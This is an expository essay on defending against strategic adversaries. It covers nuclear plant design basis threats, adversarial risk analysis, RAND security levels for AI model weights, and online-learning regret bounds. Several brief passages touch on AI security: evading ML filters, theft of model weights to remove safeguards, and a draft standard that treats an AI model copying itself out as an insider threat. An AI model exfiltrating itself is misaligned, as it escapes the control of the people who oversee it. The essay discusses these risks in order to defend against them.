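Realistic problems also have far more options than two sites and a guard. The largest game for the Los Angeles dog teams had 784 possible police actions for just seven terminals. ARMOR solved it within 80 seconds with four types of attacker, while an older method could not finish in 20 minutes when there were more than two types. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) quotes Milind Tambe, who led the work, as saying that each new security problem needs its own analysis and custom code.

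ARA needs more computation because the computer has to solve the game for thousands of possible attackers. Rios and Rios Insua concede that the calculations for real problems "would become intractable" without approximations. Banks and colleagues suggest simulating the attackers and searching for the best defence in one step, which saves computing time, but the experts still have to answer just as many questions. Zhuang and Bier propose leaving out minor targets, since the most valuable ones tend to attract most of the attacks and defences. This seems reasonable for a port with a few obvious targets, but harder to justify for a computer network, where an attacker may get in through a machine nobody considers important.

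### Computer networks and AI models

Much of the recent work is on computer security. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), which set out the approach, includes accidents and attacks in the same model. The analyst treats an accidental threat as a chance event with a fixed probability, as in a flood study, and a deliberate threat as a decision by an attacker who has seen the defences. A company can therefore account for hackers without abandoning its existing risk assessment.

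Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a user who can pay €150,000 for a safe connection, use a dangerous one for free, or use the dangerous one with a €50,000 security key. They calculate that a criminal would attack with probability 66% if there is no key and 23% if there is one, and they recommend the key. On their figures, the key remains the best choice until the chance of an attack on a user who has it reaches about 79%. That is above 66%, so the user would buy the key even without knowing that it deters criminals.

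*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024), which deals with messages hidden inside ordinary-looking data, keeps the familiar formula of likelihood times impact. It gets the likelihood by solving a game between attacker and defender, so the likelihood changes with the defender's controls. Companies whose security standards require the formula could use this method without assuming that attackers ignore their defences.

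Researchers have also applied ARA to attacks on AI models. Someone who knows exactly how a spam filter works can keep altering a message until it gets through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) treats this as the two-move game, in which the defender chooses the model's settings and the attacker sees them before choosing how to alter the data. A common defence is to train the model against the most damaging alteration within some limit. With ARA, the defender instead estimates how likely each alteration is, given the settings. This avoids preparing for attacks nobody would make, but it leaves the model more exposed if the defender misjudges the attacker.

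This kind of analysis is at an early stage for the newest AI systems. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a chapter that models criminals who use AI agents for cyberattacks as players with their own costs and information. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns AI models that anyone can download, finds that safety evaluations have begun to consider who the attackers might be, but not yet systematically.

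## Can defences be planned without estimating the chance of attack?

Adversarial risk analysis still needs probabilities for what attackers want and believe, but the owner of an American nuclear power plant can plan its defence without such probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives the owner a fixed description of an attacker, called a design basis threat. The plant's guards must be able to stop that attacker, however unlikely an attack may be.

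### The attacker in the regulations

The public part of the description, in the regulation *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (eCFR), covers well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, with silenced automatic weapons and explosives. An employee may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. The plant must also be ready for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyberattack.

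The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps secret the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs that nuclear plants must prepare for, because an attacker who knew that a plant had prepared for six people could bring eight.

Each plant uses the description to design a defence for its own site (NRC, 2007). Its staff identify "target sets", the smallest groups of equipment that attackers would have to destroy to release radiation. They arrange alarms, barriers and guards to keep attackers from reaching all the equipment in any set. Suppose attackers need six minutes to get from the outer fence to the pumps that cool the reactor, and the guards need four minutes to reach their positions. An alarm at the fence gives the guards two minutes to spare. If the first alarm is on a door that the attackers reach after three minutes, the guards arrive a minute late.

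This calculation doesn't depend on the chance of an attack. The plant also doesn't need to predict which entrance the attackers will choose, because it has to beat them at every one. This is the kind of worst-case planning Brown and Cox recommended, but it covers only attackers who fit the description.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests the plants with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. A professional team tries to reach a target set while the guards try to stop it, and both sides use laser equipment in place of live weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days, and that after 2001 the NRC began inspecting each plant every three years instead of every eight.

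Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, says that mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants the NRC had tested by 1998, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, accepts that the plants have improved a lot since then but says that 5% to 10% still fail each year.

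Failures like these give regulators real evidence about the defences, which the bioterrorism assessment lacked. But the mock attackers can use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so the exercises can't show whether real attackers would be stronger. The exercises can also be too easy. At one, GAO's auditors saw a lapse in secrecy that may have let the guards learn what to expect.

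### Choosing the attacker

NRC analysts choose what kind of attacker to plan for by studying what terrorists have done elsewhere, including how often they have used a weapon, whether they used it in a stable country or a civil war, and how well guarded the target was. For the 2003 revision, which followed the 11 September attacks, the analysts proposed an attacking group within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger group but decided that the authorities would be more likely to detect it before it could attack.

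These are judgements of likelihood, although nobody wrote down a probability. The discussion also covered cost. The NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry, among others, and asked what a private security force could reasonably defend against. GAO describes the industry's objections and what followed.

| Part of the threat | Industry's objections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was improbable, police would probably find it, and some sites had no room for the barriers | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry had proposed |
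| Weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | The analysts removed several weapons, and the commissioners later removed two more |
| Violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year for staff | The analysts kept the insider, but the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

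NRC officials told GAO that they had changed the draft because of further intelligence analysis and their view of what was reasonable to require, not because the industry objected. GAO did not show otherwise, but it said that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence because the same analysts were assessing the terrorist threat and hearing complaints about cost.

GAO criticised the commissioners more strongly. The analysts had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners are allowed to consider what a private force can handle, but they had no written criteria for judging this and had not said whether they could consider cost. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.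 GAO later reported that the NRC had stopped its threat analysts from collecting industry feedback until they had given managers an initial assessment.

A regulator who doesn't require sites to defend against a weapon because the defence costs too much is also making a judgement about probability. Suppose the defence costs $2 million a year per site, and a successful attack would cost $20 billion (an invented figure). The defence is worth buying if it lowers the annual chance of a successful attack by at least 1 in 10,000 at each site. Across the 65 sites that GAO counted, that would prevent about one attack every 150 years. A regulator who rejects the defence either thinks the weapon poses less risk than that or thinks someone else should pay.

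The design basis threat is therefore a cutoff. Plants must be ready for any attacker below it but can ignore stronger ones. This is cruder than a probability, but it requires far fewer judgements than the bioterrorism tree. Levee designers also use a cutoff, but they know the chance that a flood will exceed it, such as 1% a year. Nobody knows the chance that attackers will exceed the design basis threat.

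### Attackers above the cutoff

If a nuclear plant is not required to defend against certain attackers, someone else has to. Since 1967, NRC rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was originally about a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003 the commissioners did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against al-Qaeda, but they said that stopping an attack from the air was mainly the federal government's job. World Nuclear News reports that the 2007 version of the threat plants must defend against still left out air attacks.

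The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, recommends a similar division of labour. It advises each government to assess the threat, decide which part operators must defend against, and take responsibility for the rest. For less dangerous material, a government can use a simpler description of the attacker.

The division is sensible, since few people would want power companies to own anti-aircraft missiles. But the government's part of the defence is harder to check. GAO noted that the mock attacks did not directly test the police or other outside agencies.

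### Three intruders at Y-12

The Department of Energy sets its own design basis threats for the sites it owns. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's but included weapons that the NRC had left out. It set a still higher standard for places that hold nuclear weapons or the material for them, such as the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium.

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the outside wall of the uranium store. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers. The department's inspector general found that a critical camera had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. Officers inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance.

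The activists were far weaker than the attackers Y-12 had prepared for, so specifying a stronger threat in its plans would not have kept them out. Their intrusion shows that a defence designed for strong attackers can fail against weak ones if nobody repairs the cameras. The activists did not get into the building, however, and we can't conclude that armed attackers would have. Engineers routinely estimate how often equipment breaks down, and probabilistic methods are good for this.

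### The changes of 2026

An executive order in May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its rules and reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to have the plants run the mock attacks themselves. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the plants will do so after 2028 while the NRC observes, and that the NRC will stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that the new security inspections require about half the resources of the previous ones.

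Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the scenarios will be more realistic because owners know their plants best, and that both sides will learn more if they stop worrying about who won. The NRC will still choose the target. Lyman objects that owners will have many chances to tilt the exercises in their favour, and adds that the industry proposed much the same arrangement before 2001. Groom may be right about learning, but without the labels it will be harder for anyone to count failures, as Lyman did for the 1990s.

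In June the NRC proposed changing its security rules (NRC, 2026). The proposal would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per plant, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Plants could rely on local police for some of their armed response, or for all of it with the commissioners' approval. They would also have to provide "reasonable" instead of "high" assurance of protection, though the NRC says it has treated the two as equivalent since 2016. It estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

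UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that police officers have other duties, lack the training to fight terrorists and might arrive late. Lyman also objects to a new goal of keeping radiation doses below a limit, because a plant could meet that goal even if attackers melted the reactor core. The NRC had already said that existing plants can comply by continuing to prevent serious core damage, though they could choose the new goal instead.

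The security proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The proposal keeps the design basis threat as the standard. A plant could therefore plan for the same attacker with fewer guards and less practice, so the threat description alone is a poor guide to how well the plant is protected.

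### Planning for what an opponent could do

Military planners have tried to avoid depending on a single description of the enemy. In the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mostly by imagining two wars at about the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. Paul Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, objected that a force could do well in those two wars and badly in a slightly different one, for instance if the enemy gave less warning or closed the ports. He developed capabilities-based planning, which means planning against what an opponent could do instead of what it is predicted to do.

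Davis wanted planners to vary the conditions of a war widely, find out where each possible force fails, and then choose between the forces within a budget. If warning time, enemy strength, access to bases and help from allies can each be good, middling or bad, there are 81 combinations. Suppose force A wins easily in the ten combinations that planners think most likely but loses in 40 others, while force B, at the same price, wins less easily but loses in only 15.

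The exercise reveals a weakness in force A that a study of the expected wars would have missed. But choosing B because it loses in fewer cases treats all 81 cases as equally important, even though some may be nearly impossible. If planners discard those cases or give them less weight, they are estimating likelihood again, though they can at least see how much their choice depends on that estimate.

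The Pentagon adopted the approach in its Quadrennial Defense Review, published on 30 September 2001 but mostly written before the 11 September attacks. The review said planners should think more about how an enemy might fight and less about who the enemy would be or where a war would happen.

Emergency planners soon followed. After a presidential directive in December 2003, DHS wrote 15 disaster scenarios, of which 12 were attacks and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. By 2007 it had listed 37 capabilities the country would need to respond to them, such as emergency shelter and extra hospital capacity. A hospital that can take 500 extra patients is useful after a bombing or an earthquake, so a city can justify the beds without knowing which will happen. It still has to decide whether to plan for 500 patients or 5,000, which depends on how bad a disaster it considers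 credible.

### Keeping the system working

Resilience means keeping a system working, or restoring it quickly, whatever caused the damage. It requires less knowledge of the attacker than the other approaches. American nuclear plants rely on it for some attacks they can't stop. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) describes a 2009 rule that required strategies for limiting fires and procedures for responding to aircraft threats. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, the NRC also ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment, including pumps, for natural disasters worse than their designs allowed for. The pumps can cool a reactor after an attack as well as after a flood.

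Suppose a town has one water-pumping station. Floods and breakdowns together have a 3% chance each year of shutting it down for a month, which would cost $300 million. Sabotage would do the same damage, but nobody knows how likely it is. For the same price, the town can build a fence that stops 80% of saboteurs or a backup station that cuts the cost of any outage to $30 million.

If *s* is the annual chance of sabotage without the fence, the fence saves an average of $240 million × *s* a year. The backup saves $270 million × (0.03 + *s*), which is more for any value of *s*. The town can therefore choose the backup over the fence without estimating the chance of sabotage.

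This works only if the saboteurs leave the backup alone. If they always destroy both stations, the backup saves $8.1 million a year from floods and breakdowns but nothing from sabotage. The fence is then the better choice if the chance of sabotage is above about 3.4%. Resilience also doesn't help when the first loss is permanent, as when someone copies a secret.

### Protecting AI models from theft

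AI companies face this problem with their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't take back the stolen copy. RAND (2024) proposed five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, which work much like a set of design basis threats.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
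|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Four layers, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users |

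RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights. With the experts' help, it scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. These scores estimate vulnerability in the product formula. RAND did not estimate how often each class would attack, but the scores are still useful for planning. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company worried only about criminals can leave out defences against those methods.

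The experts disagreed mainly about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also pointed out that the levels do not show which one a company needs.

Companies use RAND's security levels loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for some dangerous abilities and recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The company says it follows RAND's goals and principles but not its list of measures, and that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the standard it then applied to its most capable models did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted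 the company. Nuclear plants are similarly exempt from defending against enemies of the United States, but Anthropic chose its exemption itself.

The European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This makes the choice of attackers easier to question, but the choice is still made by a company that will pay for the defences. At the NRC, the final decision at least rested with commissioners rather than the industry. RAND has since studied nuclear, chemical and health-care security for lessons that apply to AI, and concludes that AI security rules would need someone to verify compliance and enforce them.

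Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a standard for the highest level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They describe the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, though this doesn't commit either company. It starts with buildings and chips because these take years to prepare. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves specific defences against this for later versions. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes using the same classes of attacker to plan for someone secretly altering a model instead of stealing it.

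The classes will need revising as attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. A criminal group that SL3 was meant to stop in 2024 may later be able to use methods that RAND thought only states could manage. A company that still planned for the group's 2024 abilities would then be underprepared, even if it met every SL3 requirement.

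## What does mathematics say about facing an opponent instead of chance?

A defender who uses a design basis threat doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack, but somebody still has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Researchers in online learning, a branch of computer science, study how well a defender can do without assuming anything about the opponent. In their problems, a learner repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and finds out its loss after each round. A bank that decides every day which payments to hold for checking is in roughly this position. Mathematicians have proved what a learner can guarantee when chance sets the losses and when an opponent does, and comparing these guarantees shows exactly how much harder it is to face an opponent.

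### Regret

A learner's total loss is a poor measure of its skill, because an opponent might make every option expensive. Researchers use regret instead:

regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight)

Suppose a bank switches between two fraud filters and misses 320 frauds in 1,000 days. Filter A alone would have missed 300 and filter B alone 400, so the bank's regret is 320 − 300 = 20. A method counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed choice.

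Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, explains that a learner can't succeed by fitting a statistical model to the opponent, because the opponent can change how the data are generated as soon as the learner acts on an estimate. Brown and Cox's attacker does the same by reading the defender's ranking and then choosing differently.

### Following the leader

The obvious method, called following the leader, is to choose whichever option has the lowest total loss so far. It works very well against chance. Suppose option 1 fails at random in 40% of rounds and option 2 in 60%, and each failure adds 1 to the loss. Bad luck may put option 2 ahead for a while, but however long the game lasts, the learner loses on average only about 1.3 more in total than someone who knew the better option from the start.

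de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a sequence of losses that ruins this method. In the first round, option 1 costs 1/2 and option 2 costs nothing. After that the costs alternate: (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. Option 2 leads after the first round, so the learner picks it and loses 1. Now option 1 leads, so the learner switches and loses 1 again. Over 1,000 rounds the learner loses about 999, while either option alone would have lost about 500.

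Nobody has to react to the learner during this game, because anyone who knows the learner's rule can write out the whole sequence beforehand. The sequence also looks harmless, since each option fails about half the time. If option 1 instead has a loss of 1 in each of the first two rounds before the alternation begins, option 2 always has the lower total loss afterward, and the learner's regret is only 1/2.

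### Why randomising helps

An opponent can defeat any predictable rule for picking one of two options by working out the learner's next choice, then assigning a loss of 1 to that option and 0 to the other. The learner then loses all 1,000 rounds. The two options' losses add up to 1,000, so one of them must have lost 500 or less, and the regret is at least 500. This is Cover's impossibility result, named after the information theorist Thomas Cover. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) uses it to explain why guarantees carry over in only one direction. A method with low regret against every opponent also has low regret against chance, but one that does well against chance may fail against an opponent.

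A learner who tosses a coin each round would lose only about 500 rounds to this opponent, who knows the odds but not how the coin will land. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, say that randomising lets the learner "surprise" the adversary. But a coin isn't enough by itself. If option 1 never failed and option 2 always did, the coin-tosser would still lose about 500 rounds, all of them avoidable. The learner therefore has to adjust the odds gradually, based on how each option has performed.

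Exponential weighting, also called Hedge, does this. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to

e^(−η × that option's total loss so far)

where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the odds react. If η is 0 the learner tosses a coin, and if η is enormous it follows the leader. With *N* options and *T* rounds, setting η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*) keeps the expected regret below √(*T* ln *N* / 2) for any sequence of losses. For two options and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the limit on regret is about 19.

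On the alternating sequence, the two options are never more than half a point apart when the learner chooses, so the learner picks the leading option only 50.9% of the time. The opponent therefore gains very little from knowing which option leads.

| Losses over 1,000 rounds | Best fixed option | Following the leader | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% and 60% | 400 | 401 | 410 |
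| Alternating | 499.5 | 999 | 509 |

Exponential weighting suffers about 9 more losses than following the leader against chance but 490 fewer against the opponent, so it seems the better choice for anyone unsure which they are facing. De Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop method gets most of both benefits by alternating between following the leader and a form of exponential weighting. Its regret is at most about 5.6 times that of following the leader, plus a small constant, and on the worst sequences it grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

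Randomising helps only if the opponent has to commit before seeing the result of the draw. A police force can draw lots for its patrols every morning, as in Los Angeles. This doesn't work for a fence, because an attacker can look at it before deciding where to climb.

A learner that can adjust its choice gradually may not need to randomise. In one of Orabona's examples, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 and its loss is the square of its error. If it always guesses the average of the past numbers, its regret stays below 4 + 4 ln *T*, or about 32 over 1,000 rounds, even when the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess. The average moves less as the record grows, so the opponent can't keep forcing the guess from one extreme to the other.

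### Seeing only one result

The learner in these examples finds out how every option would have turned out, but defenders often see only the result of the option they chose. A guard at the north gate, for example, doesn't learn what would have happened at the south gate. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. The learner must therefore sometimes try options that look bad, in case they have improved or were never as bad as they looked.

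Against chance, the regret can be as low as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of rounds. One method that achieves this, called UCB, calculates the best plausible average result for each option, given its record, and picks the option with the highest figure. An option with a short record has a wide range of plausible averages, so the learner keeps trying it until the record is long enough to rule it out. With failure rates of 40% and 60%, no consistently good method can have a long-run regret much below 2.5 × ln *T*, which is 17 after 1,000 rounds and 34 after a million.

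Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Auer and colleagues with Exp3, a method for the same problem with an opponent. It uses exponential weighting, but has to estimate the losses of options it didn't choose. If it had a one-in-four chance of choosing an option, and it chose that option and lost 1, it records a loss of 4. This makes up for the three times in four when it would have chosen another option and recorded no loss for this one, so the recorded losses are right on average.

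Over *T* rounds with *N* options, the Exp3 algorithm keeps the expected loss within √(2*TN* ln *N*) of the best option's. With two options, this gap is at most 53 after 1,000 rounds and 1,665 after a million. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a lower bound of order √(*NT*), so no method can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore doubles the unavoidable regret against chance but multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret against an opponent by 32. An opponent is much harder to face than chance in this sense. But a regret of 1,665 losses in a million rounds is less than 0.2%, so a defender who plays often enough can do nearly as well as the best fixed option without knowing anything about the opponent.

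### Tampering with the evidence

In many real problems, most of the uncertainty comes from chance and a little comes from an adversary. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A website learns which advertisements people like by showing them and counting clicks. An advertiser can use bots to make searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and then not click on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular.

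Some methods built for chance test every option for a while and then permanently drop the losers. Someone who corrupts a few early results can get the best option dropped, and no later results will reveal the mistake. Methods that keep exploring, such as UCB, are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who can alter the feedback can make UCB choose a bad option in nearly every round, while the total size of the alterations grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

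Lykouris and colleagues address this by running several copies of the learner at different speeds. The slower copies learn from only a small random sample of the rounds, so they receive only a small share of the corrupted results. When a slower copy eliminates a bad option, the faster copies drop it too. The regret then rises in proportion to the total corruption. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that no method that keeps its logarithmic regret when nobody interferes can do much better.

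A website could use a method like Exp3 from the start, but *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) warns that the guarantees of such methods are often much weaker when the losses really are random. For a long time, it seemed necessary to choose between a method for random losses and one for adversarial losses. Some early attempts to avoid this choice started with the first kind and switched permanently to the second once the data looked suspicious.

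Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) gives a simpler answer. Its method resembles Exp3, but an option's probability falls more gently as its losses mount than it would under exponential weighting. The method achieves the best possible growth rate against both chance and an opponent, with no advance information about which it faces, and it also tolerates corrupted results. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a short proof. Defenders who repeat a decision many times therefore have much less reason to argue beforehand about whether the threat is random or strategic.

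*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that altered feedback can steer even learning methods designed for opponents. This is consistent with their guarantees, which apply to the losses the learner observes. For example, if false reports make a bad advertisement look popular, a learner that keeps showing it has low regret as measured by those reports.

### Opponents who react

The problem is harder when the opponent remembers what the learner did. For example, a gang might demand $100 a week from a new shopkeeper. If the shopkeeper refuses, the gang breaks a window that costs $100 to replace. The shopkeeper doesn't know that the gang gives up on anyone who refuses in the first week and comes back every week to anyone who pays.

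The shopkeeper pays, and after 100 weeks has lost $10,000. An analyst calculates the regret of always paying by comparing this loss with what refusing would have cost in each of those weeks, given what the gang was doing. Refusing would have meant a broken window every week, for the same total of $10,000, so the regret is zero. But a shopkeeper who had refused from the start would have lost only $100.

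Ordinary regret changes the learner's choices while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed, as the bioterrorism event tree did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner could even lower its regret by provoking the opponent until every alternative looks equally bad. They propose a different measure:

policy regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss if the learner had used the best fixed option from the start and the opponent had reacted to that)

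The shopkeeper's policy regret is $9,900. If the opponent doesn't react to the learner's past choices, the two measures are the same.

No method can guarantee low policy regret against every reacting opponent. Arora and colleagues' proof is short, and the shopkeeper's case contains nearly all of it. Another gang might do the reverse, leaving alone anyone who pays in the first week and punishing anyone who refuses. The shopkeeper must choose in the first week, before anything can reveal which gang this is. Whatever odds the shopkeeper uses to choose, at least one of the two choices has a probability of 50% or more, and some possible gang punishes that choice forever. Against that gang, the expected policy regret is at least half of $9,900. It grows in proportion to the number of weeks, and better learning later can't reduce it.

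The proof requires an opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, the learner can stick with one option for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory. After the first few rounds of each block, the opponent is reacting only to the current option, so the learner can observe that option's long-run loss. The learner then treats each block as a single round of Exp3.

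Learning in blocks is slow. With two options and an opponent who remembers one round, Arora and colleagues' guarantee is roughly 4.3 × *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds and is large. For 1,000 rounds that is about 430, or 43% of the rounds, which makes the guarantee almost useless. For a million rounds it is about 43,000, or 4%, with each block lasting 47 rounds. A website could manage a million rounds, but a government that revises its airport security once a year could not.

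The comparison is also limited to fixed options. To learn whether random patrols would do better than a guard at one gate, a police force has to list "patrol at random with these odds" as an option and try it long enough for criminals to respond.

### Choosing for the worst case

A government chooses many defences once and keeps them for years, so it cannot learn from repeated rounds. Robust optimisation, the worst-case method that Brown and Cox recommended, is meant for this situation. The planner lists the conditions or probabilities that seem possible, called the uncertainty set, then compares actions by their worst results over that set.

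A hypothetical border agency can afford either road scanners or mixed patrols. With scanners, smuggling causes $10 million of harm a year if it all comes by road and $90 million if it all comes by sea. With mixed patrols, the harm is $40 million either way. Experts think 75% of smuggling will come by road.

| Share assumed to come by road | Worst expected harm with scanners ($ million) | Worst expected harm with mixed patrols ($ million) | Better choice |
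|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 75% | 30 | 40 | Scanners |
| 65% to 85% | 38 | 40 | Scanners |
| 60% to 90% | 42 | 40 | Mixed patrols |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 90 | 40 | Mixed patrols |

The top row shows ordinary expected loss, and the bottom row leaves out the experts' estimate entirely. The two middle rows are examples of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the planner starts from an estimated probability distribution and guards against every distribution close to it. This is a reasonable compromise when the estimate is informative but imprecise. But caution has a cost, because an agency that chooses mixed patrols suffers $10 million more harm a year if the experts were right.

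But the middle rows can be misleading when the source of the harm reacts. The range from 65% to 85% reflects experts' uncertainty about smugglers' present habits. Once the scanners are in place, the smugglers may all move to the sea, which would raise the harm to $90 million. An agency that wants protection from this has to include in its uncertainty set what smugglers could do after seeing the defence. A range based only on present habits ignores that reaction, just as the event tree's single number does.

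Planning for the worst of everything is often too expensive. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting how many things a plan assumes will go wrong together, a limit known as a budget of uncertainty. Suppose a water company sets aside money to repair ten sites, each of which needs $1 million in a normal year and $3 million in a bad one. Covering the worst case at every site takes $30 million. If the company assumes that at most three sites will have a bad year at once, it needs $16 million.

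If each site has a 10% chance of a bad year, independently of the others, the chance that more than three sites have a bad year together is only 1.3%. The company has nearly halved the cost by accepting a small, known risk. The 1.3% figure doesn't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't damage sites independently. The limit of three then has to come from a judgement about how many sites the saboteurs could reach, as in a design basis threat.

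### Losses that end the game

All the regret guarantees assume a known limit on the loss in a single round, usually set at 1, and the bound on regret grows with that limit. If one round could cost $1 billion, exponential weighting with two options keeps the expected regret over 1,000 rounds below about $19 billion. A card company can accept a few extra stolen cards while it learns, but this approach makes no sense for a pathogen release, because the learner may not get another round to use what it learned.

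Arora and colleagues cite Ryabko and Hutter's proof that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes. Limiting the opponent's memory has much the same effect, because the learner can recover once the opponent forgets. If a mistake is permanent, the defender faces a worse version of the shopkeeper's problem and has to rely on what is known before the first round.

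Robust optimisation can account only for catastrophes that the planner has put in the uncertainty set. Mixed road and sea patrols were the safe choice in every version of the border agency's problem that allowed enough doubt, but they would do nothing about smugglers who started using drones.

Online learning is less exposed to this kind of surprise, because the learner needs to list only its own options, not the opponent's. A new type of fraud still costs the bank money, and the bank will shift towards whichever filter catches more of it. If neither filter catches any, the bank's regret will be close to zero even though it loses money every day.

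## Should an assessment of an adversary be published?

The NRC keeps part of the design basis threat for nuclear plants secret because attackers might read it, a concern that doesn't arise when NASA and ESA publish lists of asteroids that might hit Earth.

Defenders can also influence an adversary who reads what they publish. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out that a government can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists, but not hurricanes or unreliable machines. It can bargain with terrorists too. These methods all work by changing what the adversary believes or wants, so they depend on what the defender reveals.

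### Good locks and empty alarm boxes

Suppose a thief will break into a warehouse only if the chance of success is at least 25%. A company has ten warehouses that look alike from the street. The thief would get past nine of the locks 10% of the time, and past the faulty tenth lock 90% of the time. A thief who knows this, but not which lock is faulty, has an 18% chance at a warehouse picked at random and stays away. If the company publishes a security review that identifies the faulty lock, the thief goes to the tenth warehouse. But if the company replaces that lock before publishing, the review may deter thieves who had assumed the locks were worse than they are.

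A company that announces its locks are good would deter few thieves, since a company with bad locks could announce the same thing. Thieves have more reason to believe the results of a break-in test by outsiders, which a company with bad locks would fail. But once well-defended companies publish such results, thieves may turn to the companies that publish nothing.

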